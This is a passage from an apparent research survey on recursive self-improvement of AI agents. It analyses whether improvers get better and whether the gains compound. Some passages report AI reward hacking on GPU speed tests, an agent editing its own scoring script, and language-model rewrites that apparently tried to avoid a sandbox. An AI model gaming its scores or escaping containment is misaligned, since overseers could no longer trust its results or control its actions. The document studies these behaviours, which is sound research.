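The improver is a set of written instructions and the model that follows them. The target model fills every role, including scheduler and meta agent, so no stronger model supplies the ideas. Nothing revises the meta agent, and no agent can edit the scoring code, the held-out tasks or the release rule. Lenat similarly protected a block of EURISKO's code from being edited by the program.

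Tan and colleagues give the example of a system that makes changes and declares a task finished without checking the result. The data operator writes training examples that include the missing check. The scaffold operator uses the same material to add two memory entries and a skill, which take effect immediately. The scheduler then can't train the model on the original examples, because they describe the system before these additions, so it has to collect new ones. Once the model has been trained to check its results, the added entries and skill are redundant, and the scaffold operator can delete them if accuracy doesn't fall.

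### Two copies of one system

Tan and colleagues measured progress on four benchmarks, which cover command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), software problems (SWE-bench Pro), graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The first term raised the average score by 10.9 points. The researchers then gave the original improver and the updated improver each a copy of the released system and an equal budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

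The gain fell from 10.9 points in the first term to 7.2 in the second because the system had become harder to improve. The original improver gained only 4.9 points from the same start in the second term. Without the second copy, the fall would have wrongly suggested that the update had made the improver worse.

Chen and colleagues describe the general problem. Let g(s, I) be the average gain that improver I produces from starting system s. A swap test measures

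g(s, I′) − g(s, I),

where I′ is the later improver and s stays the same. An ordinary run shows only g(S₀, I₀), g(S₁, I₁), g(S₂, I₂) and so on, with the system and the improver changing together. In Chen and colleagues' example, two systems, A and B, both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a run uses its early improver on A and its later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. Matching the starting scores doesn't solve the problem, and neither do more runs of the same kind.

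Averaged over five runs, the updated improver's advantage was 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.7 on SWE-bench Pro, 2.6 on the science questions and 3.3 on the mathematics problems. The mathematics test has only 60 problems, so 3.3 points means about two more correct answers per run. The size of the advantage is uncertain. If each answer were an independent random draw with the released system's success rate, the average advantage of 2.3 points would have a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The true standard error could be lower, because a model answers some questions correctly every time and others never, or higher, because two runs of the same improver can produce different systems.

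It is also unclear how general the better improver is. The meta agent learned from a term on these benchmarks, and the updated improver then worked on the same ones. Its new instructions could contain good general advice about when to train a model, or mostly lessons about these tasks and this model. A swap test with another model and other tasks would help separate the two.

### Five terms with and without updates

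Tan and colleagues continued both versions for five terms. The table shows the points gained, with the figures for terms 3 and 4 calculated from the totals.

| Term | Without meta-agent updates | With meta-agent updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 | 5.5 |

This longer experiment resembles a frozen-improver control, but the version without updates was not completely frozen, because its scheduler could still rewrite the operators' instructions. In that version, 38% of these edits were still in use one term later, compared with 68% in the version with updates. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of the meta agent, rather than the benefit of all changes to the improver.

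The budgets were equal in each term, but the researchers counted the resources used for the meta agent's updates separately. That is reasonable for the swap test, which measures how well a finished improver performs. But those resources also matter to somebody deciding whether to run the meta agent at all, and the unchanged version might have used them for more work on the system.

Tan and colleagues describe the widening gap, from 2.3 points after the second term to 5.5 after the fifth, as compounding. But a constant advantage in every term would also widen the gap. Compounding in the stricter sense requires the improver gain itself to grow, and here the extra gain per term shrinks. The shrinking gain is hard to interpret because the two versions no longer start each term from the same system. The version with updates starts from a higher score and may have less left to improve. Starting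 both versions from fresh copies of the same system each term would have shown whether the improver was still getting better.

The researchers also ran the loop with only the data and scaffold operators on six leading models whose weights they couldn't change. Each model improved its own scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain was 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. These results show that the scaffolds of strong models can still improve considerably, but not whether the improvers got better or worse, because each model had only one improver and one line of descent.

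### AIDE²: improving an agent that improves code

In AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, an agent in an outer loop rewrites a research agent. The research agent receives code, such as a script that trains a machine-learning model, along with a way of scoring it, and rewrites the code until it has spent a fixed amount of money.

The weights of both agents' language models stay fixed. During the main run, the research agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model from Google, and the outer agent, which proposes changes to the research agent, used Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.7. The research agent used the cheaper model because testing that agent costs far more than proposing a change to it.

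A research agent's grade is a meta-utility, the average score of the programs it produces. The tasks cover machine learning, contest-style optimization problems, and the design of scaffolds for other agents. Designing scaffolds is close to what the outer agent does, so the grade is probably a better measure of skill at rewriting agents than the Self-Taught Optimizer's parity score was.

The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but Srikanth and colleagues grade it on hidden data. This separation mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible scores.

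At step k, the outer agent a_out reads the earlier research agents and their grades, g, and writes a new one:

a_k = a_out(a_{<k}, g(a_{<k})).

In practice, the outer agent edits the best agent so far. It has no index k because it stays the same throughout the main run. It is Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but the outer agent produces the whole series of better research agents, and these do not write their own successors.

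The main run took eight days and produced 99 proposals, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Chen and colleagues calculated that a loop trying 99 equally good proposals will accept 4.2 on average, because some get lucky scores. The three complete runs of AIDE² accepted seven, four and two, an average of 4.3. Real proposals differ in quality and some crash, so the calculation is only a reference point, but it shows why the agents needed a separate test.

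### A clear gain on ordinary tasks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. All the agents started with the same code and used the same model. On three of the benchmarks they had the same spending limit, and on FML-Bench they had the same step limit. Figures after ± are standard errors.

| Benchmark | What the agent improves | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Production agent |
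|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programs for optimization contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | Entries for machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | Machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | A physics-based weather model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

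The comparison between the starting agent and its successors is a swap test, although Srikanth and colleagues don't present it this way. Both are improvers that start from identical programs. The successors clearly did better, which is good evidence of an improver gain on ordinary tasks. The comparison is also more extensive than the Self-Taught Optimizer's test on five tasks. But all the agents in the table come from one run, so the results don't show how good an agent a typical run would produce.

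Some of the gain came from removing a weakness in the starting agent, which pasted the full history of its attempts into nearly every prompt. As the history grew, the agent completed fewer steps for the same money, and some runs stopped because the prompt became too long for the model. The agent from step 85 used a short summary instead. On ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, its prompts were about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. If at least 15% of its programs had bugs, it also added up to three recurring error messages to the prompt.

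The new agent's search method resembled those of GPT-4's improvers. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program. The new agent had five strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite, and mostly chose between them by upper confidence bounds, a bandit method that GPT-4 had also tried. Every five steps, it switched to a different strategy and continued from the best program, so that it could try a new approach without losing its progress.

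Like the Self-Taught Optimizer, AIDE² kept a feature that had no effect. A new rule was meant to prevent the agent from selecting a program with a lucky score. It penalized scores far from the median of the best candidates, but the penalty never changed the candidates' order, so it never changed the agent's choice.

In another accepted change, the new agent patched one task's scoring script, which had crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair may still account for part of the rise in the grade, which is another reason to rely more on the four separate benchmarks.

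A better optimizer could also be better at exploiting a faulty score, so the researchers tested for this with code for graphics processors. The agents tried to make pieces of code run faster in isolation, and the researchers then put the results into real training programs. They counted a result as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speedup in real use. This happened in 55% of 38 cases with the starting agent and 32% with the agent from step 85. The production agent's rate was 39%, about three cases more than the step-85 agent's, so that difference could easily be chance. The drop from 55% is larger and at least gives no sign that the run made the agents more prone to exploit faulty scores.

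### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues argue that self-improvement can speed up only if the loop discovers agents that are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them. They tested this in six runs of 50 steps each, which they call an ignition test. Every run started from the agent from step 47. In three runs, the outer agent was a copy of that agent, so it was rewriting its own code. In the other three, Weco's production agent did the rewriting.

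The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The discovered agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs per agent too few to establish a difference in either speed or final quality. Elsewhere they describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so a difference of 0.002 is almost no evidence that either agent is better.

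The result still rules out one possible failure, that an agent evolved to solve programming tasks would be very bad at rewriting agents. This agent also performed about as well as a product that people had spent two years developing.

But the discovered agent showed no visible advantage here, although it had done better on ordinary tasks. It had beaten the production agent clearly on ALE-Bench and by a smaller margin on MLE-Bench. On WeatherBench 2 its average score was nearly double the production agent's, although the production agent's results varied widely between runs. Skill at ordinary tasks and skill at improvement can differ, as Zelikman and colleagues had warned. With three runs each, the comparison could also have missed a real advantage.

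Another possible explanation is that better scaffolds can't raise Gemini 3 Flash's grade much further on these tasks. The main run ended at 0.778, and both sets of runs in the ignition test ended within 0.004 of that. If there is such a limit, two improvers of different quality would reach about the same grade, and the number of steps they needed would be the more useful measure. The final grades also favour lucky agents, since each is the best of many noisy grades. Tests on the four separate benchmarks would avoid this problem, but Srikanth and colleagues considered them too expensive. Even without those tests, six runs of 50 steps would take about 24 days of machine time at the pace of the main run.

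The test also leaves out the agent from which the main run began. A tie with a strong human-built improver is compatible with a large gain over that starting agent. Running the starting agent in the outer loop as well would have shown whether 47 steps had made its successor any better at rewriting agents. AIDE² gives good evidence that the agent got better at improving ordinary programs, but no evidence about whether it got better at improving improvers.

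### Skill updaters and successive meta agents

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sivia*, tested an updater, a component that revises an agent's skills. According to Chen and colleagues, the learned updater did better than the initial one when both started from the same skill and findings and had equal budgets.

The Sivia test is narrower than MetaRSI's. MetaRSI's improver has to work out what is wrong with a system, choose a remedy and carry it out, so its 2.3-point advantage could come from any of these steps. In the Sivia test, both updaters already have the findings, so any difference between their results must come from how they use them. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an updater has become better at finding problems.

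*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five improvers instead of two, giving each of the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial task agent. This design can show whether improver gains grow, hold steady or shrink from round to round.

Chen and colleagues report that the evolved meta agents did better, but this overall result fits any of the three patterns. They also describe the budgets as only partly matched, so a rising curve could partly reflect larger budgets.

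In these tests, everything except the improver has to be the same at the start. Chen and colleagues excluded two experiments that had seemed to qualify. In SwarmRSI, a system of scientific agents, the later improver started the new tasks with a store of past research that contained parts of solutions. In *Hyperagents*, where the meta agent can rewrite its own code as well as the task agent's, the researchers moved both agents together to a new kind of task. In both cases, the later improver may have done better because it had a head start.

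Whether a later improver beats an earlier one can also depend on the language model behind it. Chen and colleagues note that the Self-Taught Optimizer's later improver beat the seed with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open-weight model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a model as an improver before and after retraining it to optimize workflows, and the retrained version did better. That gain came from the new weights, so it isn't evidence about rewriting code around a fixed model.

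### What a frozen improver can show

MetaSkill-Evolve, a system by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), has a fast loop that revises the skills an agent uses for its tasks and a slow loop that revises the meta-skill, which contains the method for revising skills. The different speeds make sense because one round of tasks can show whether a new skill helps, but judging a new way of revising skills takes several revisions.

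The researchers found that the full system did better than a version whose meta-skill stayed frozen. Chen and colleagues again class the budgets as only partly matched. The slow loop uses additional model calls, and if the frozen version didn't get as many extra calls for its fast loop, some of the advantage may come from extra computation.

*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner version of this control. The system's exploration policy guides its search for improvements and can change during a run. The researchers compared this evolving policy with a fixed, human-designed one at a matched budget, and Chen and colleagues report that the evolving policy did better.

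When budgets are equal, such a control shows whether a system does better by letting its improver change or by using its whole budget on the task. A swap test can't show this, because it doesn't count the resources used to develop the later improver.

The control can't show that the later policy in Dream-RSI would do better than the earlier one from the same starting point, because the two runs soon have different programs to work on. If the evolving run finds a program in its second round that is unusually easy to improve, all its later gains could come from that program, even if every subsequent change to the policy was useless. Repeating both runs many times would show whether the advantage was reliable, but not which version of the policy produced it.

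The control also doesn't show that the policy has to keep changing. If the human-designed policy was poor, a single good replacement in the first round could account for the whole difference. A new run that started from the beginning with the final policy, frozen, could test this. If it did as well as the run with the evolving policy, the benefit would come from the policy the system had found, and later users could copy it.

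MetaRSI is the only system here with results from both designs. The two results agree, but neither includes the cost of the updates. The table lists the comparisons and gives the number of runs for those whose results include scores.

| System | What changed | Design | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRSI, second term | The improver's instructions | Swap test on two copies of one system | Equal, not counting meta-agent updates | Original +4.9 points, updated +7.2; five runs |
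| MetaRSI, five terms | The scheduler's instructions | With and without meta-agent updates | Equal per term, not counting the updates | Without +20.7 points, with +26.2; five runs |
| AIDE², ordinary tasks | The research agent's code | Swap test on identical starting programs | Equal cost on three benchmarks, equal steps on one | Later agents better on all four; three or ten runs per task |
| AIDE², ignition test | The agent in the outer loop | Swap test on one research agent | 50 steps per run | Production agent 0.782, discovered agent 0.780; three runs each |
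| Sivia | The skill updater | Swap test on one skill and one set of findings | Equal | Learned updater better |
| RSIFlow | The meta agent, rounds 0 to 4 | Swap test on one task agent | Partly matched | Evolved meta agents better |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | The meta-skill | Frozen-improver control | Partly matched | Evolving version better |
| Dream-RSI | The exploration policy | Frozen-improver control | Equal | Evolving version better |

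## Does improving the improver compound?

Several experiments from 2026 found that a later improver did better than an earlier one when both started from the same point. Compounding would also require these gains to grow from round to round, which no experiment has established. Few researchers have run a test that could show this. Every run produces a curve of scores, but the curve can rise for reasons other than compounding.

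### Why a rising score can't settle the question

Because the system and the improver change together in an ordinary run, its scores can't separate a better improver from an easier starting point, as Chen and colleagues prove. In their example of two systems that both score zero, a run uses its early improver on A, where any improver gains 0.1, and its later one on B, where any improver gains 0.8. The results would be exactly the same if the two systems were equally easy and the later improver were eight times as good:

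| Explanation | Early improver on A | Later improver on A | Early improver on B | Later improver on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is better | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The run gives only the first and last columns of numbers, where the explanations match. A swap test on A also gives the second column, where they differ by 0.7.

More runs don't help if a given system always comes with the same improver, because each run then produces the same two columns. In practice, two runs can by chance pair the same system with different improvers, which supplies some of the missing comparisons. But systems that change their improver only through their own retained edits come close to always pairing a given system with the same improver. The proof also assumes that researchers can detach an improver and run it on any system. This is easy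 with MetaRSI's written instructions but harder with Gödel Agent, whose solver and improver are functions in one running program and can come to depend on each other.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the improver has stopped getting better when it hasn't. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, the starting score is 0, and the first improver closes 20% of the gap to a perfect score. The second closes 25% of the remaining gap and the third 31.25%, so each improver is 25% better than the last. But the score rises by 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19.

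| Round | Share of the gap closed | Score at the start of the round | Rise during the run | Rise from a fresh copy of the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 31.25% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 39.1% | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 48.8% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

A swap test would produce the last column, where each improver beats the one before it and the margin grows from 0.05 in the second round to 0.10 in the fifth. The improvements are compounding, even though the run itself is slowing down.

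Even this series has to end, because the ninth improver would need to close 119% of the gap. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves more generally that when a quality score has a maximum, the gains from repeated revision must eventually shrink to zero. For example, if the maximum is 1, a system that starts at 0.40 and whose score never falls has 0.60 left to gain, so it can gain 0.01 or more in at most 60 rounds. Gains on such a scale will therefore shrink in any sufficiently long run, whether or not the improver is still getting better.

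### What 26 studies tested

To find out how researchers support their claims, Chen and colleagues searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. In 26 of the 90, the researchers claimed that the improver itself had got better.

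| Comparison between improvers | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test with equal budgets | 4 | MetaRSI |
| Swap test without a stated equal budget | 3 | RSIFlow |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 | Dream-RSI |
| Another comparison, such as with a different method | 9 | Gödel Agent |
| None | 3 | |

Of the 26 studies, 23 made some comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test with equal budgets: the Self-Taught Optimizer, MetaRSI, Sivia, and the experiment in which Lee and colleagues retrained a model to optimize workflows.

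In 22 of the 23 comparisons, the researchers' own process did better. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the group includes only studies that claim a better improver, and researchers are less likely to make that claim after an unfavourable result. In AIDE², for example, Srikanth and colleagues ran a matched swap test, found no clear difference and made no such claim, so their study isn't among the 26.

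The reliability of the counts varies. An AI assistant first coded all the studies. A human then independently coded a random sample of 30, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes were the human's. The third reader sided with the human 174 times, so the assistant had got about a fifth of the sample's 900 entries wrong. For most other studies, no human checked the individual codes.

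The counts of improver comparisons are more reliable because an independent coder read all 43 studies for which the question arose. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, and on whether a comparison existed and had equal budgets in 72%. Half of the 16 disagreements were only about whether a paper stated that its budgets were equal. The top row has just four studies, so one or two different judgements would change its count noticeably. But even with the three swap tests that lack a stated equal budget, the total would be only 7 of 26.

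Searching for a phrase also misses research that doesn't use it, such as Promptbreeder and Hyperagents. The phrase has also become popular recently, with 106 of the 173 papers appearing after August 2026. As a check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 works that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists as representative of the field, only two of which were in the search results. Eight of the 20 claimed a better improver, and seven of those made some kind of matched comparison, but only the Self-Taught Optimizer had a swap test. The shortage of swap tests is therefore not limited to papers that use the phrase.

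### The Self-Taught Optimizer, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents

Chen and colleagues class the Self-Taught Optimizer's result as mixed because it depended on the language model. Zelikman and colleagues tested the improver from every round on the same kind of parity task with the same starting solution, so their curve is a series of swap tests, which is an unusual strength. However, the curve is too short to reveal compounding, and the seed improver used much less of its budget than later improvers could. Gödel Agent provides much weaker evidence because Yin and colleagues ran neither a swap test nor a frozen-improver control.

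*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the disputed case. It puts a task agent and a meta agent into one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including its own code. The language model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of versions, favours high-scoring ones when choosing which to modify, and adds the modified versions to the archive. The researchers ran it for 100 iterations on two jobs at once, both predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated robot. During the run, the meta agent added a performance tracker and a memory of what earlier versions had tried.

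The researchers then moved agents from these runs to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and measured how well each one could improve a task agent in 50 iterations. The transferred agents did far better than the original ones. This was counted as a swap test in both the first coding and the independent coding, but Chen and colleagues overruled that classification because the transferred task agent may have provided a head start.

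The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November, after the audit's cut-off, includes a test that separates the two parts. Each figure is a median over five runs.

| What the researchers transferred | Gain after 50 iterations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

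This answers the objection about the head start, because the runs that transferred only the meta agent began with the same task agent as the runs that transferred neither part. Both lasted for the same number of iterations, so the gap of 0.62 must come from the meta agent. It is less clear that they used equal computation, since a meta agent that consults a memory may use more per iteration. Chen and colleagues warn that an equal number of proposals doesn't guarantee equal computation.

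The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The original task agent scores zero on grading because its answers aren't in the required format. Much of the later meta agent's advantage could come from fixing the format reliably, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts. The gain was smaller in a run where format was not a problem, which combined a transferred meta agent with a strong existing grader. In that run, 200 iterations raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

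Hyperagents provides a good swap test on a job the meta agent had never worked on. But it compares only two generations of meta agent, so it measures a single gain in the improver and can't show whether gains grow from one generation to the next.

### The case that gains accumulate

MetaRSI and Hyperagents provide the best evidence for compounding. MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original from the same starting point, and the version with updates then extended its lead over five terms. Hyperagents shows that a better improver can remain useful when the task changes, which is necessary for later gains to build on it.

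Zhang and colleagues also tested accumulation directly by letting the transferred meta agents continue to change for 200 iterations of maths grading. The agents finished at 0.640, against 0.610 for runs that started from scratch, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers note that progress becomes harder at higher scores, which may explain the small lead but doesn't show that the transferred agents had a larger advantage. They describe the results as "supporting the possibility of compounding" and say in their introduction that they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

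Some researchers use "compound" in a weaker sense. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked whether an optimizer that never changes can improve an agent a second time, on a larger set of tasks, without undoing its earlier work. Two of their three optimizers raised the score in the second round. The third lowered it from 68.2% to 59.1%. Those percentages fit 22 tasks with two attempts each, so the drop amounts to four attempts out of 44. The most successful optimizer was the product of RELAI.ai, where the researchers work. Success on this test means the agent keeps its gains, which can happen without any change in the improver.

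### The case that gains fade

There are many more examples of gains fading, but most come from ordinary runs. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), language models develop an agent by revising its scaffold and retraining its model. In most runs, the first version they tested brought most of the total gain. The paper's plot of selected runs shows only two improvements in the long stretch after the early gains, both from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to suit it.

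Chen and colleagues collected similar cases. ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms, gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for AI agents that do research on training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower score.

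Neither growing nor shrinking gains show whether an improver is getting better. ECG-RSI's gains had almost disappeared by the third round. But in a separate comparison with equal budgets, a version whose improver kept changing did better than one whose improver was frozen after the first round, so the later changes to the improver were apparently worthwhile.

Gains in ordinary software work may level off in the same way. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* reports slowing gains on the programming benchmark SWE-bench and across 401 real working sessions with AI agents. Gains also levelled off in a comparison set of 9,395 sessions from before such tools existed, so the paper draws no conclusion about the cause.

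Tests with a common starting point are more informative, and they give some support to the view that gains fade. In *RSIFlow* (2026), successive meta agents worked on the same initial task agent, and their ranking depended on whether the job was programming, using tools or answering questions. If improvement compounded steadily, each meta agent would beat its predecessor on most jobs. The agent that AIDE² discovered only tied with a human-built one at rewriting agents, and MetaRSI's extra gain per term had shrunk by the fifth term. Zelikman and colleagues also had the impression that GPT-4's changes got smaller over ten rounds, though they didn't measure it.

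These tests were small or only partly controlled, so they don't rule out compounding. But the tests with a common starting point deserve more weight than the curves, and they support the view that the improver got better once, rather than repeatedly and by growing amounts.

### How the surveys of 2026 read the record

Wu and colleagues reached much the same view in September. They concluded that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but that no study had yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. In *What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026), Liu, Feng and colleagues stressed that a gain in one round doesn't guarantee another, and that a better agent isn't necessarily a better improver.

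An earlier survey with the same main title as Wu and colleagues' is more sceptical, partly because its criterion is stricter. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classified 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard. They reserve the term "open-ended" for systems that also change the standard. A system such as MetaRSI would not qualify even if its gains compounded, because none of its agents may edit the scoring code. The survey also dates from July, before most of the direct comparisons between improvers appeared.

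*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of evidence from L0 to L3 for robots and other physical systems. At L0, a robot corrects itself during one attempt, and at L1 it keeps what it has learned. At L2, it also revises how it learns. L3 requires proof that the revised method produces larger gains from the same starting points, with matched resources and independent tests. One successful swap test is therefore enough for L3, and the scale has no level for compounding.

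The agreement among these surveys shows that even researchers who follow the field closely don't regard compounding as established. But the surveys draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### What would show compounding

To show that improvement compounds, Chen and colleagues require repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows over a stated number of rounds, and they require the total cost to be reported. Researchers would save the improver from every round, run them all on the same starting systems, repeat the whole procedure several times, and check whether the difference between successive improvers grows. Some of the starting systems should themselves be improvers, as in AIDE²'s ignition test, though that test compared only one pair of agents.

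Such an experiment would need many runs, because growth in a gain is harder to detect than the gain itself. With three improvers whose average results are r₀, r₁ and r₂, the growth is

(r₂ − r₁) − (r₁ − r₀) = r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀.

If each average has a standard error of s, the standard error is √2 · s for a single gain and √6 · s for the growth from one gain to the next. With MetaRSI's five runs, the standard error of a single gain was roughly 1.4 points, so s is about 1 point and the standard error of the growth is about 2.4 points. Detecting a one-point increase in the gain at two standard errors would take about 120 runs of each improver.

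Accounting for computation can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose three successive improvers gain 2, 3 and 4.5 points over their predecessors, but finding them takes 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 model calls. The gains grow by half each time, while the gain per thousand calls falls from 2 points to 1.5 and then to 1.1. Someone with a fixed amount of computing power would see progress slow. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they claim is growing.

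*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers another measure, the work needed for a further improvement. A system shows recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can achieve a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. This avoids some of the problems with scores that have a maximum, but it also has a limit. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, at most 999 successors in a row can each reduce the work for an improvement of the same size. If each successor halves the work, only one step is left after nine generations. After that, the gains can continue only if the improvements get larger or the problems get harder.

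## What recursion can do while the model stays fixed

In a system with a fixed model, only code and text carry over from one round to the next. The model is no more capable when it writes the hundredth change to the improver than when it wrote the first. The system can still improve, mainly by searching the model's proposals more effectively, storing experience, gaining new tools and checks, and moving some of the model's work into ordinary code.

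### What can grow around the model

Search helps because a model's best proposal is often much better than its typical one. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a fix in one attempt, fifty independent attempts will find it 92% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, fifty attempts will find it only 0.5% of the time. A better improver can allocate attempts more effectively or word its prompts so that good proposals become more likely, but the model still has to generate them.

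Running more copies of the model doesn't get around this limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that choosing the best of several agents' answers reaches the same ceiling as the best single agent, only sooner. A majority vote can beat the best agent, provided that fewer than half of the agents fail on any given task. When 30 agents from one model family attempted 55 programming tasks, a majority failed on 23 of them, including some that no agent solved.

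Different scaffolds can bring out different abilities in a model. In *HELIX* (2026), one scaffold solved 52 of 100 tasks, while a collection of scaffolds solved 79 between them. Part of this gap may be luck, since repeated attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more tasks than one attempt. To benefit from the collection, a system needs a way to recognize the right answer.

Stored experience, such as the memory that Hyperagents' meta agent added, changes the information the model has when it makes a proposal. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm. A fixed language model controls the arm and reads a short list of rules and facts. A language model also proposes changes to the list after reading records of failed attempts, and any number in a fact must come from the robot's own measurements. With the lists from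 five runs, the robot passed 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out episodes than it did with the original text.

The robot mostly learned to use the language model more efficiently. It needed 14% to 26% fewer requests because it packed more actions into each one. Each episode allowed a fixed number of requests, so this left more of them for finishing the task. The advantage might shrink if the limit were higher. Stored text also has a drawback, as *MetaRSI / RSI2* points out, because additions to a scaffold take up space in the prompt on every call.

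New tools and checks can make the same proposals more useful. Suppose 5% of a model's proposed changes are improvements, and a test accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Only 32% of the accepted changes are then improvements. If a better test lowers that 10% to 1%, the figure rises to 83%, although the model's proposals are no better. A fixed model can write such a test itself. *Audit the Scaffold* gives the example of an agent that writes a script for running a test in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check patches it previously couldn't.

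A check is less reliable if the improver can edit it. Zelikman and colleagues tested 10,000 rewrites per model, starting from a seed improver that included an instruction to run code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. A simple text search found apparent attempts to avoid the sandbox in 0.42% of GPT-4's improvements and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. Adding a warning didn't lower either rate.

Ordinary code can also take over work that the model does unreliably. If a model gets each step of a 20-step calculation right 95% of the time, it gets the whole calculation right only 36% of the time. A correct program gets it right every time. Even if the model writes a correct program in only one attempt out of five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one, and a good test can find it. Gödel Agent made this kind of change when it replaced its language-model solver for the Game of 24 with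 a search program. The whole system can therefore be more accurate than the model is when it answers questions itself.

### Why the model still sets a limit

The same model proposes every change to the improver. Its ability to write and judge these changes depends on its weights and on what the surrounding code provides, such as past failures, test results and better prompts. The weights are fixed, so only what the code provides can improve from round to round. Further improvements usually get harder to find because the run has already made the easy ones. A solver can call a stronger model, as some of Gödel Agent's did, but this brings in new weights.

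Tests can replace some of the model's judgement, but without a good test, the model may have to judge its own work. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, stayed the same.

*Audit the Scaffold* assumes that rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of programs a fixed model can reach, and that every set of weights W has a maximum quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. If both assumptions are true, the gains from rewriting must eventually stop, but they need not shrink steadily before then. Only a change to the weights or the model's architecture could raise the maximum.

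Neither assumption is a theorem, and the second means little without a limit on computation. A weak model may be able to write a loop that tries every possible program. With unlimited time, this loop would find any solution that a test can verify, but with a realistic budget it would find almost nothing. *HELIX* accordingly describes an agent's observed capability as a function of the model, the scaffold, the task, the budget and the verifier. A fixed model limits what a system can do, but the limit depends on the other four factors.

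### Weaker models in the same loop

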